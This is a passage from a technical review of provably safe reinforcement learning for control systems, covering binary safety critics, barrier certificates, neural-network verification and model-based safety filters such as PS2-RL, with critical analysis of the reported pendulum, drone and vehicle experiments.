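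Specifying a few states that are known to be safe can rule out many solutions. No working state outside C can enter C, so a solution that accepts some state must also accept every state from which the system can reach it without failing. Specifying that state 2 is safe leaves {1, 2} as the only solution. Specifying that a car parked one cell from the wall is safe rules out every solution with an imaginary wall. For the pendulum, if a region around the upright position is specified as safe, the solution must include all the states from which the motor can return the rod to that region. These should make up most of the largest safe set, because a motor with torque to spare at some angle can also lift the rod from there.

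### How the network learns

Castellano and colleagues use a network that takes the state and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each action. They round it at one half to get the critic's verdict. Training starts from a set of state-action pairs that someone knows to be safe, either because they lie close to a balanced position or because they come from a controller with a safe record. Then it repeats a cycle:

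1. Run some episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently considers safe, and store every transition.
2. Give each stored transition a label by working out the right-hand side of the equation, using the network's own verdict on the next state. Keep the transitions whose label is unsafe.
3. Train the network on the known safe pairs and the unsafe transitions until it classifies all of them correctly.
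4. Work out the labels again, since the network has changed. If it now gets any of them wrong, return to step 3.

Relabelling spreads the unsafe label, 1, backwards from failed states. A failed state gets this label directly. Once the network has learned that, the transition that led there gets it too, followed by any earlier transition from which every continuation is unsafe.

Without the known safe pairs, a network that called everything unsafe would pass the check in step 4, because its labels would all be 1 and it would agree with them. Castellano and colleagues found in practice that the safe pairs help prevent this collapse. These pairs can't be derived from the equation. They are easy to find for a pendulum, but for a walking robot somebody must first produce a controller they trust in at least a few situations.

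The check only requires the network to classify an action as unsafe whenever its label is unsafe. If the label is safe but the network classifies the action as unsafe, the algorithm leaves that transition out. For example, if the known safe data contain only the action of staying in state 2, a network that rejects state 1 passes the check, although {2} is not a solution of the equation. Omitting this direction is less harmful than omitting the other, because the proof that the system can stay in C and never fail uses only the enforced rule. The omitted rule serves to keep the critic from being too cautious.

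Castellano and colleagues do not prove that the retraining ever ends. It would end if the critic were a table that started with every action marked safe. Each round could then only change entries from safe to unsafe, so the changes would have to stop, and the result would be the largest safe set. In a network, all the states share the same weights, so correcting the output for one state can make the output for another wrong. The network probably still starts with every action marked safe, as the table does, because a network trained only on examples marked safe will tend to mark everything safe.

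### A failure missing from the data

The theorem requires the equation to hold everywhere, but the algorithm enforces it only on the stored transitions. In the three-state machine, suppose the data contain both transitions from state 1 (staying and moving to 2) and both from state 2 (staying and moving to 3), but not the one from state 3 to failure. A critic that classifies all three states as safe then passes every check the algorithm makes, because all four labels are 0 and match its outputs. More data of the same kind would not expose the error. A filter that uses this critic will let the machine move to state 3, where failure is certain.

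This example is missing one transition out of five or six. In a continuous state space, nearly all transitions are missing, so the result depends on how the network interpolates between samples.

The algorithm has a partial remedy, because it explores with actions that the network labels safe. If the network wrongly labels state 3 safe, the machine will sooner or later go there and fail, and the failure will enter the data. The algorithm is therefore most likely to discover the dangerous mistakes, but it discovers them by failing. In 2021, the same researchers wrote that unsafe events during training are unavoidable for a learner without a model. They also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, their procedure finds the unsafe pairs in a finite number of steps on average. This is their nearest answer to the problem of missing transitions, but the procedure tries pairs one at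 a time, and a continuous state space has infinitely many. The 2024 paper gives no bound on how many samples are enough, or on how far from a sample its label can be trusted.

Two of its authors later came closer to such a bound, for a different kind of controller. In *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) sped up model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. They solved many planning problems in advance and stored the answers, so the controller could look up an action instead of planning. This made it 100 to 1,000 times faster.

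Their guarantee covers the states between the stored ones. Suppose a stored action takes a stored state to a point at least ε inside the permitted region, and the dynamics can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor of L in one step. If the system is within ε/L of the stored state and takes the same action, it will land within ε of that point and so stay inside the region. If every permitted state is within ε/L of a stored state, the system never leaves the region.

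The number of stored states grows exponentially with dimension. With ε = 0.1 and L = 2, each stored state covers a distance of 0.05 in every direction. If the permitted region is a cube with sides of length 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, covering it takes ten stored states per axis, which comes to 100 in two dimensions, ten billion in ten and 10^40 in forty. The method also assumes that a safe plan exists from every permitted state, but finding a region where this holds is what a safety critic is for. The argument can't be applied directly to a binary critic, because the argument depends on how far the next state is from the edge of the safe set, and a binary critic records only whether that state is safe.

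### The pendulum experiment

The 2024 test used the inverted pendulum with its five torques. Each episode ended after 200 steps or when the rod fell. The known safe data were a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. Castellano and colleagues retrained the critic after every ten episodes and repeated the whole run with five random seeds. For comparison, they trained the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues with a network of the same size.

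They compared failures during training, the share of safe episodes afterwards and the *entropy* of the resulting controller, which measures how varied its choices are. Both controllers chose at random among the actions that their critic allowed, so the entropy is the logarithm of the number of allowed actions, averaged over safe states. It is 0 if the critic allows one action and about 1.61 if it allows all five. Entropy is therefore a reasonable measure of caution, which is needed because a critic can easily prevent failures by forbidding almost everything.

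The binary critic led to clearly fewer failures during training. After training, it had both a very high safety rate and high entropy. The discounted critic reached a perfect safety rate only at the highest thresholds, where its entropy was low. In plots for three of the torques, the region the binary critic accepted shrank as unsafe transitions accumulated, and Castellano and colleagues report that it ended up inside the true safe set.

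The exact safety rate is unclear because the paper's text calls it "perfect" and the figure caption calls it "almost perfect". The difference is small for a user but matters for the theorem. If the network satisfied the equation everywhere, a controller that took only the actions it allowed could never fail from a state the critic accepted. A single such failure would prove that the network is not an exact solution, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network passed its own check on all the data.

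The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of discounting. The baseline used γ = 0.9999, and 0.9999 to the power of 200 is about 0.98, so an event at the end of an episode still kept 98% of its weight. In the exact discounted solution, a state from which the rod must fall within 200 steps can therefore score at most 1.57 × 0.02, or about 0.03 radians (less than two degrees). A threshold of that size would cancel the bias for every fall that could happen within an episode. If the baseline needed a higher threshold, imperfect training is the more likely cause. With γ so close to 1, the contraction is also very weak, so the baseline got little of the benefit that researchers use discounting for.

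The two methods also differed in their data and training. Only the binary critic had the known safe data. It learned by classification with repeated relabelling, while the baseline used ordinary Q-learning with settings taken from Hsu and colleagues.

The two methods also explored differently. The binary method always chose among actions that its critic classified as safe. For the baseline, the paper lists an exploration factor that starts at 0.95 and, by the formula given, falls only to 0.57 by the end of training. If that factor is the share of actions chosen at random, as is usual in Q-learning, it could explain many of the baseline's falls even if the discount had no effect. A more informative experiment would give the discounted critic the same safe data and exploration rule, then vary only γ. The result shows only that the complete binary method worked well on a pendulum, and better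 than one version of the standard method. Castellano and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

### Work since 2024

The group's later research has mostly been on other topics. The news on Castellano's website, which runs to January 2026, covers faster planning, learning from expert demonstrations and energy storage, but no extension of the binary critic. The storage project does involve reachability. In *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage*, Tapia, Castellano and colleagues (2025) studied a battery that trades electricity for profit and is meant to end the day with between 5 and 7 megawatt-hours in reserve. One of their methods was ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor and a penalty for missing the target. Another trained a price forecast together with the trading decisions. Both tended to finish with only 3 to 4 megawatt-hours. A penalty permits this kind of miss,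 which a strict safety critic is supposed to exclude.

Other researchers have kept the discount, among them Rao, Fisac and their colleagues. The researchers who proposed the binary critic appear to have published a test of it on only one system, the pendulum.

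## Proving properties of the trained network

The binary critic of Castellano and colleagues can satisfy its equation on every stored transition and still be wrong about a state missing from the data. Other researchers try to prove that a trained network is right at every state in a given region, including those that were never sampled.

### Why tests are not enough

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network can have zero training error and still break the safety conditions almost everywhere. More samples help less as the dimension rises. Suppose the states a critic gets wrong fill a cube whose side is a tenth of each variable's range. In two dimensions, one random state in a hundred lands in the cube. In ten dimensions, only one in ten billion does, so a billion random tests would have about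 a 10% chance of finding even one mistake.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a mistake of this kind in a network that other researchers had used as a safety filter on a real robot dog. The network rated a starting state safe, but the robot's own controller then steered the robot from that state into an obstacle. The network's score turned negative only on the way there.

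In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) argue that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for safety-critical use. They studied decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, as controllers for a cart that must keep a pole upright. Several earned close to the maximum reward, but the verifier could not prove any of these safe for 200 steps, and for one it could prove safety for only 27. A high average reward is therefore a poor guide to whether a controller can be proved safe. These controllers may still have been safe, because the verifier overestimates the range of states the system can reach and so can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

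A proof is still only about a model of the machine, but within that model it leaves no state untested.

### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

The simplest thing to prove is that a system with a fixed controller never fails from a given set of starting states. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that proves this. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions, which read as follows when positive values mean safe:

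1. B is negative at every failure state.
2. B is zero or positive at every starting state.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, it is rising as the system moves.

To fail, the system would have to go from a state where B is at least zero to one where B is negative. It would have to cross the zero level, which the third condition makes impossible.

In continuous time, the dynamics f give the speed at which each state variable changes, and B changes at the rate

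$$\dot B(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial B}{\partial x_i}\, f_i(x)$$

For example, suppose a system has one variable x that always drifts back towards zero at speed |x|. The system starts with x between −1 and 1, and it fails if x reaches 2 or −2. The function B = 1.5 − |x| is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.5 in the failure set and at least 0.5 at the start. Where B is zero, |x| is 1.5 and shrinking at a rate of 1.5, so B is rising at that rate.

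The conditions are inequalities, and B can satisfy them without being the true safety value or satisfying any Bellman equation. Researchers verify conditions like these instead of the equation mainly because a network can satisfy an inequality with some margin, but will almost never satisfy an equation exactly.

A barrier certificate covers only the actions the controller takes. Wang and colleagues verify a *control barrier function*, which leaves the choice of action open. Every permitted state must have at least one action that keeps the function from falling faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. The allowed rate of fall shrinks to zero as the value does, so the value never becomes negative if the controller always chooses such an action.

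### Training against counterexamples

A neural network can serve as B, but somebody has to find weights that meet the conditions everywhere. The usual method is a loop:

1. Train the network on sampled states.
2. Give it to a verifier, a program that searches the whole region for a state that breaks one of the conditions.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, add this *counterexample* to the training data and go back to step 1.
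4. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop.

FOSSIL, a software tool for finding barrier certificates, works this way. The retraining cycle of Castellano and colleagues looks similar but has no such verifier.

König and colleagues measured how much the counterexamples contribute. For the cart and pole, they traced each failure back ten steps and started half of the new training episodes there, because a controller can't learn to avoid a failure that has already happened. The average length of the safety proof rose from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. With counterexamples, the loop got as far in two rounds as it did in ten without them. In a second task, where a car must rock itself out of a valley within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs ended with a controller proved to succeed from every starting position.

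Verification is usually the slow step. Most of the networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But N neurons have up to 2^N patterns, and an exact verifier has to account for all of them, although it can often rule out large groups at once. Wang and colleagues put the limit for exact verifiers based on logic solvers at around 20 neurons.

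### Bounding a network over a whole region

A cheaper approach is to compute limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in a region. The certificate B = 1.5 − |x| is itself a small network with two ReLU neurons:

$$B(x) = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose a verifier has to prove that B is positive for every x between −1 and 1. Over that range, each neuron outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting both maxima from 1.5 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on B, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because subtracting both maxima treats the neurons as if they could both output 1 at the same x, when one of them is always zero.

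Splitting the range solves this. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always off, so B is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The same bound holds for x between −1 and 0, with the neurons swapped. Both halves pass, so the whole range does too. Combining bounds with splitting in this way is called *branch and bound*.

Verification becomes harder with more variables. Let B = n + 0.5 − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with two neurons for each of n variables. Its true minimum over the cube from −1 to 1 is still 0.5, but each unsplit variable lowers the verifier's bound by 1. The verifier must therefore split every axis to prove that B is positive, which produces 4 boxes in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about a trillion in forty.

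Better bounds can remove the need to split. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and the second never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so B is at least 0.5 without any splitting. The same argument covers all n variables at once and needs only a single box, even for n = 40. CROWN, which Wang and colleagues use, carries straight-line bounds like these through a network layer by layer. In real networks, the gap between the bound and the true value tends to grow with each layer, so verifiers still have to split.

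Wang and colleagues put this verifier inside the training loop. It starts with a few large boxes and divides only those that fail, down to a minimum size. Boxes that still fail supply new training data. On each box, it bounds the network, the network's slope and the dynamics, and treats the three as independent, which makes the result more conservative. The method is sound, but a failed proof doesn't show that the network is wrong. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and on navigation in a plane, and they acknowledge that the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the state dimension.

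### Set-based training

Kranzlmüller and colleagues removed the separate verifier by training on whole sets of states, rather than the sampled points used in ordinary training. They compute the loss from bounds that hold for every point in a set, so a loss of zero proves that the network has the required properties throughout those sets.

The sets are *zonotopes*. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of a list of directions. A box is a simple example, but zonotopes can also be slanted, so they can represent two quantities rising and falling together, which the crude bound above ignored. At each training step, the method passes the failure set and the starting set through the network and encloses the possible outputs.

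The third condition is harder, because it applies where B is zero, and that surface moves whenever the weights change. The method therefore looks for it afresh at every step. It splits the state space, discards the parts where B cannot be zero and covers the rest with zonotopes. Over each of these it bounds the rate at which B changes. The loss, again with positive values meaning safe, is

$$\max(0,\ \overline{B}_F + \varepsilon) + \max(0,\ -\underline{B}_0) + \sum_i \max(0,\ \varepsilon - \underline{\dot B}_i)$$

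The first term uses the highest value that B could take in the failure set, and the second uses the lowest value it could take at the start. The sum uses the lowest rate of change over each piece of the zero surface. The small number ε makes the inequalities strict. No term can be negative, so if the total is zero, all three conditions hold everywhere.

This makes training favour functions whose properties are easy to prove, which an ordinary loss does not do. With the crude interval bound, for example, the certificate 1.5 − |x| would have a loss of 0.5 from its starting states alone, so training would keep changing it even though it is already valid.

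The method found a valid certificate in every run on 13 benchmarks, which had two to nine state variables and were each tested with ten random seeds. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, compared with 47.7 seconds for FOSSIL, which succeeded in 80% of its runs. FOSSIL ran on the more powerful computer. FOSSIL was faster on four of the benchmarks, all of which had only two or three variables.

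Dimension explains little of the variation in these times. The slowest benchmark had two variables and an exponential term in its dynamics. Set-based training took 19.0 seconds on it, and FOSSIL took 0.1. The nine-dimensional benchmark took 1.1 seconds.

The likely reason is that the high-dimensional problems had very simple answers. For every system with more than three variables, the network was a single linear layer, which is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, so its zero level is flat. The certificate for the eight-dimensional system consists of nine numbers. That system starts in a small cube on one side of the state space, and its failure set is a small cube in the opposite corner that takes up about one part in 214 million of the volume. A flat surface can separate the two. Robots rarely have failure sets like this. For example, a humanoid that must keep every joint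 within its limits can fail in any of dozens of directions.

Experiments with other networks support this reading. On a four-dimensional linear system, the single layer succeeded in every run and took about a second. A deeper network with five neurons in each hidden layer succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs, and those took between 99 and 440 seconds on average. On the two-dimensional exponential system, the single layer never succeeded. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that the network needed depends more on the dynamics than on the dimension.

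The paper also describes the method as having polynomial complexity. This holds for one training step and a given number of pieces of the zero surface, but nothing limits how many pieces a curved surface in many dimensions will need. In all the benchmarks with six or more variables, the paper splits the space along only two axes, which was enough for a flat surface. Training is also not guaranteed to bring the loss to zero.

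The proof covers a system with exactly known dynamics and no control input. It shows that the system is safe from the given starting states, but not which actions would be safe from other states.

### Verified critics

In a paper first posted in July 2024, Yang and colleagues came closer to that with a verified value function. They fix a controller and train a network to estimate the lowest safety margin the system will reach under that controller. They then prove that every state the network marks safe lies outside the failure set, and that the controller's next step from any such state leads to another state marked safe. The marked states therefore form a control-invariant safe set, and a safety filter can use the controller as its fallback.

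Training starts with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues and a discount factor of only 0.9, which leaves a large bias that the later stages correct. A fast search along the boundary of the safe set finds counterexamples in batches, and the network trains on them. When the search finds no more, an exact verifier checks the network, and any counterexample it finds triggers more training.

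The value networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The method succeeded on all nine tasks:

| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Retraining (s) | Final proof (s) | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 28.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 31.4 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | 175.0 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 184.7 | 1.4 | 75% |
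| Planar quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | 55.3 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | nonlinear | 83.3 | 171.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | 321.7 | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | 333.7 | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 853.8 | 5.5 | 40% |

The last column gives the share of states found safe in 100-step simulations that the verified network also marks safe. The final proof took 5.5 seconds for the six-dimensional arm and 171.5 seconds for the cart and pole, which has four variables. Here too, proof time depended more on the dynamics than on the dimension. But retraining got slower as the dimension increased, because counterexamples became harder to find, and the arm needed 15 attempts at a proof.

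Two additions made these results possible. The first penalizes neurons that switch on or off between nearby states, which leaves the verifier fewer linear pieces to check. Without it, verification of the planar quadrotor hit a two-hour time limit.

The second addition counters shrinkage of the safe set. The easiest way to remove a counterexample is to mark more states as unsafe, and if training does this often enough, the safe set ends up empty, as happened with the robot arm. Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded the network for including permitted states from which the controller steps straight into the safe set. The share of safe states kept rose from zero to 40% for the arm and from 1.4% to 40% for the cart and pole.

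For the nonlinear tasks, Yang and colleagues replaced the true dynamics with a second ReLU network fitted to data, because the exact verifier can handle only piecewise linear functions. The proof therefore holds only for that network, and they leave the fitting error to future work. The robot dog's model omits its legs and has five variables, which give its speed and the positions of the goal and the obstacle.

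A value function also needs a model at run time to predict the next state, which a critic Q(s, a) avoids by taking the action as an input. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) verifies critics of this kind. The verification requires that whenever the critic accepts an action, the current state lies outside the failure set and the next state has at least one action that the critic accepts.

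In the theorem about binary critics, the same two facts follow from the equation. Li and colleagues instead prove them directly for the trained network. To show that an acceptable next action exists, they train a second network to propose one, and the condition holds if the critic accepts it.

An ordinary network with two layers of 32 neurons failed this test in all four tasks, ending verification with an empty safe set. Li and colleagues traced the failure to how an action affects the value. The effect is roughly the product of the action and a quantity that depends on the state, and ordinary networks represent products badly. The researchers therefore built a network with two branches, each with two layers of 32 neurons, and multiplied their outputs. One branch took the state alone and the other took the state and action together. With this network, the verified safe sets had sizes between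 0.47 and 0.69.

The tasks were small, with three to six inputs, counting state and action together. The largest was a robot arm with four state variables and two action variables. Li and colleagues report no verification times and name high-dimensional tasks as future work.

Nobody seems to have applied such a check to the binary critic, although it should be easier there because, with only five torques, no second network is needed. The verifier would search for an action that the critic accepts but that leads to a state where it rejects all five torques, or for an action that it accepts in a failed state. The times above suggest that checking a pendulum critic of similar size might take seconds or minutes. The check would require a model of the dynamics, which the original method does not need.

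### The tools and their limits

Verifiers have improved quickly, but mostly at checking single decisions rather than safety over many steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes single-decision tools as the most mature. Such a tool can prove, for instance, that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses to drive forward, whatever the noise in its sensors, but it doesn't check what happens afterwards. In the survey's comparison, methods that propagate bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl were the most promising. Verification over many steps still has no standard set of benchmarks, and most methods for it assume that the dynamics are known.

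Marzari and colleagues also note that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Some newer tools reduce this burden by giving up certainty. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every input that led to an unsafe decision. A sampling method mapped 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Sampling is useful for finding faults, but it does not prove that a network is safe.

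Verifiers can handle image classifiers with far more inputs than any system in the table. Yang and colleagues explain that this success doesn't carry over to safety critics, because the verifier has to check a critic over the entire state space rather than only for small changes around one picture.

### What complexity theory says

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but a method that always quickly determined whether one exists would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that verification is already this hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the problem stays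 hard after small random changes to the weights, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to a few contrived networks.

These results concern the worst case. Verification can still be easy for some networks, such as those Yang and colleagues trained to have few linear pieces, and for systems with helpful structure, such as monotone ones, where a higher starting state always leads to higher later states. Even in the worst case, the running time could grow more slowly than exponentially. If P and NP differ, which is still an open question, the results rule out only an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every network.

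*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how verification time depends on the number of inputs, which for a safety value function is the state dimension. The known algorithms take time of about N^((ℓ−1)d), where N is the size of the problem, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. For three layers, the exponent is about 20 with ten inputs and 80 with forty. The paper uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in n. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can substantially improve on the way the verification exponent grows when depth and inputs increase together.

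The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published in October, gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a computer-checked proof, and OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month. Arguments that relied on the hypothesis to show that exponential time is unavoidable therefore no longer hold. Verification is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on the hypothesis.

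The refutation removes one reason to think that a fast verifier for high-dimensional critics is impossible, but it does not provide one or speed up today's verifiers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

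## Checking a learned policy's actions against a model

Hsu and colleagues describe an alternative in which each action is checked against a model before the machine carries it out, so an engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the network.

The toy car six cells from the wall at speed 3 crashed because its critic wrongly allowed it to keep that speed. A filter with a model would prevent this crash because it checks actions by simulation and never uses the critic. It would first simulate keeping speed 3 for one step, followed by full braking. The simulated car is three cells from the wall after the first step and one cell away after the second, and then it hits the wall. The filter therefore rejects the action and brakes at once, which stops the real car three cells from the wall.

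A poor fallback controller makes the filter more restrictive but no less safe. If the fallback brakes too gently, more simulations end in a crash, so the filter overrides the learned policy earlier. It still accepts only actions from which that fallback can stop the car.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated two-wheeled car. Both used the same learned fallback controller. One relied on a learned critic, while the other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. Over five training runs on each of two tasks, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The critic allowed some, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The benchmark has more than 40 observed variables, but far fewer matter physically for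 a car on a flat floor among fixed obstacles. The filter's model was also perfect, because the car drove in the same simulator.

### Safety from one simulated path

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, build on a refined version of this check, the *backup control barrier function*. It works as follows:

1. An engineer proves that a small region is safe and that a simple controller keeps the machine inside it. For a drone, this could be the states close to a steady hover.
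2. A fallback controller, the *backup policy*, tries to bring the machine into that region from elsewhere.
3. At every control step, a computer simulates the backup policy from the current state over a fixed period T.
4. The filter allows an action only if the simulated path will still avoid the failure set and end in the small region.

The states from which the simulated path succeeds form a control-invariant safe set. A machine that starts in one of them and follows the backup policy moves along the simulated path, reaches the small region and stays there, so the simulation also succeeds from every later state. This argument holds however the backup policy was obtained, even if it is a neural network that nobody has analysed.

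Whether a state belongs to the set depends on the sign of one number:

$$h(x) = \min\{\, \min_{0 \le t \le T} g(\Phi(x,t)),\ g_B(\Phi(x,T)) \,\}$$

Here Φ(x, t) is the state that the backup policy reaches after time t, g is the safety margin, and g_B is a second margin that is positive inside the small region. The filter evaluates h only at the machine's current state, whereas a learned barrier certificate has to be correct everywhere, so nobody needs to store the safe set or verify a formula for it. Yun and colleagues estimate that the main computation that depends on the state dimension n scales as about n³ per simulated step. Going from 10 to 40 variables multiplies that computation by 64, while a grid with 100 points per axis would grow by a factor of 10^60.

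The simplest filter accepts an action or replaces it with the backup's. The barrier version can make smaller corrections. It calculates D_t(x, u), the rate at which action u changes the margin predicted for each moment on the path, and requires

$$D_t(x,u) + \alpha\, g(\Phi(x,t)) \ge 0$$

for every t up to T, with a similar condition at the end of the path. In the simplest case α is a positive constant. If the predicted margin at some moment is 0.4 metres and α is 2 per second, the action may reduce that prediction by at most 0.8 metres per second. The backup policy's own action always satisfies the conditions, because following it leaves the predicted path unchanged. The filter therefore always has at least one action to choose from.

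How much the filter forbids depends on the backup policy. Engineers usually design one by hand, often as linear feedback around a steady state. Such a policy is easy to analyse, but it can recover from only a small part of the largest safe set. A longer simulation enlarges that part but adds conditions to check at every step.

### PS2-RL

PS2-RL, a framework Yun and colleagues published in June 2026, learns the backup policy instead. In the first phase of training, a state scores β^N if the policy reaches the small region in N steps without failing, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. With β = 0.99, a state scores 0.61 if the policy arrives in 50 steps and 0.37 if it takes 100, so the policy learns to recover quickly. As in other reach-avoid problems, discounting cannot give a positive score to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Errors in the learned scores would do no harm, since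 the filter simulates the policy and does not use the scores.

The second phase trains another network, the task policy. Its output passes through a *projection layer*, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that meets all the conditions. The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network's output would change the corrected action. The network therefore learns to perform well with the corrections in place.

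The safety theorem holds for any task policy, including an untrained one. It guarantees that the machine will never be in the failure set at a control step, on these assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic and exactly known, and the action enters them linearly.
- The small region and its controller have a proof of safety.
- The machine starts in a state from which the simulated backup path succeeds.

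The exact conditions apply at every moment of the simulated path, but a computer can check only a finite number of moments. The machine also holds each command until the next control step. A drone climbing at 5 metres per second moves 10 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second, so it could cross a limit between two checks. Yun and colleagues rule this out by assuming sufficiently smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

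PS2-RL was tested on two simulated tasks in which the target path is designed to leave the permitted region. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables must track a wave that extends 2.5 metres to either side of the centre line, in a lane that allows only 1.8 metres. In the second, a drone with ten state variables (three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation) must track a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, under a 3-metre ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

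| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error (m) | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Accept-or-replace filter (MPS) | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| Explicit barrier function (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
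| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| Limit on average cost (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| Limit on average cost (CPO) | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |

No safe controller can bring the error to zero. In the lane task, the wave sometimes leaves the lane, so a controller that followed it perfectly inside the lane and ran along the edge the rest of the time would still have an error of about 0.35 metres over whole cycles. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is therefore a good result.

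The learned backup policy accounts for much of the improvement. In the drone task, it could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. In a separate test of the lane task with a longer simulated period, the learned policy's safe set covered 98% of the largest safe set, as computed on a grid for one speed.

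Yun and colleagues describe ten dimensions as a range in which earlier provable methods struggle or become impractical. The table supports this for performance, since both earlier provable methods followed the loop far less closely, though they kept the drone below the ceiling in every episode. The controller with a high penalty and no proof broke the limit in only about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres. Compared with that controller, PS2-RL has a proof and about half the error.

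The drone task is also easier than its ten variables make it seem. If the model leaves out air resistance, only four numbers determine whether the drone can stay below a ceiling: its height, its vertical speed and two that give the direction of "up" relative to its body. A grid can handle four dimensions. Yun and colleagues ran a harder version with two side walls, where sideways motion matters too. PS2-RL again had no violations in 10,000 episodes, with a position error of 0.74 metres.

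The check is fast enough for most robots. On one data-centre graphics card, choosing an action took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle, 0.62 milliseconds for the drone and 0.82 milliseconds for the drone when walls were added. The walls raised the number of conditions from 110 to 312. The drone's backup policy took 40 minutes to train, and its task policy took 12.75 hours.

The trained task policy is not safe by itself. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer after training, the share of safe drone episodes fell to 0%. When they added the layer only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. They have not yet tested the method on hardware, where the model would no longer be exact.

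### Whether a filter lowers performance

The difference between the two PS2-RL backups, 0.53 metres against 0.97, is performance lost to caution. Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not cause such a loss. Their theorem concerns the perfect filter that Hsu and colleagues describe, which is based on the largest safe set.

A perfect filter leaves a safe policy unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. Any other policy, once filtered, behaves like some safe policy. The best reward available with the filter is therefore the best that any safe policy can earn. For the learner, the filter and the machine together form one fixed environment, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will also converge on this one, and it will never cause a failure while learning.

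In their summary, Oh and colleagues require only a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but their theorem assumes a perfect one. The argument extends to any filter that leaves at least one of the best safe policies unchanged. Yun and colleagues prove a similar result for PS2-RL. Its best policy is the best among those the backup policy permits, so it is the best safe policy overall only if the backup permits that policy. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not limit how much performance can be lost to an overly cautious filter. For example, if a filter treats the wall as four cells nearer than it is, a car can never complete the task of parking one cell from the real wall.

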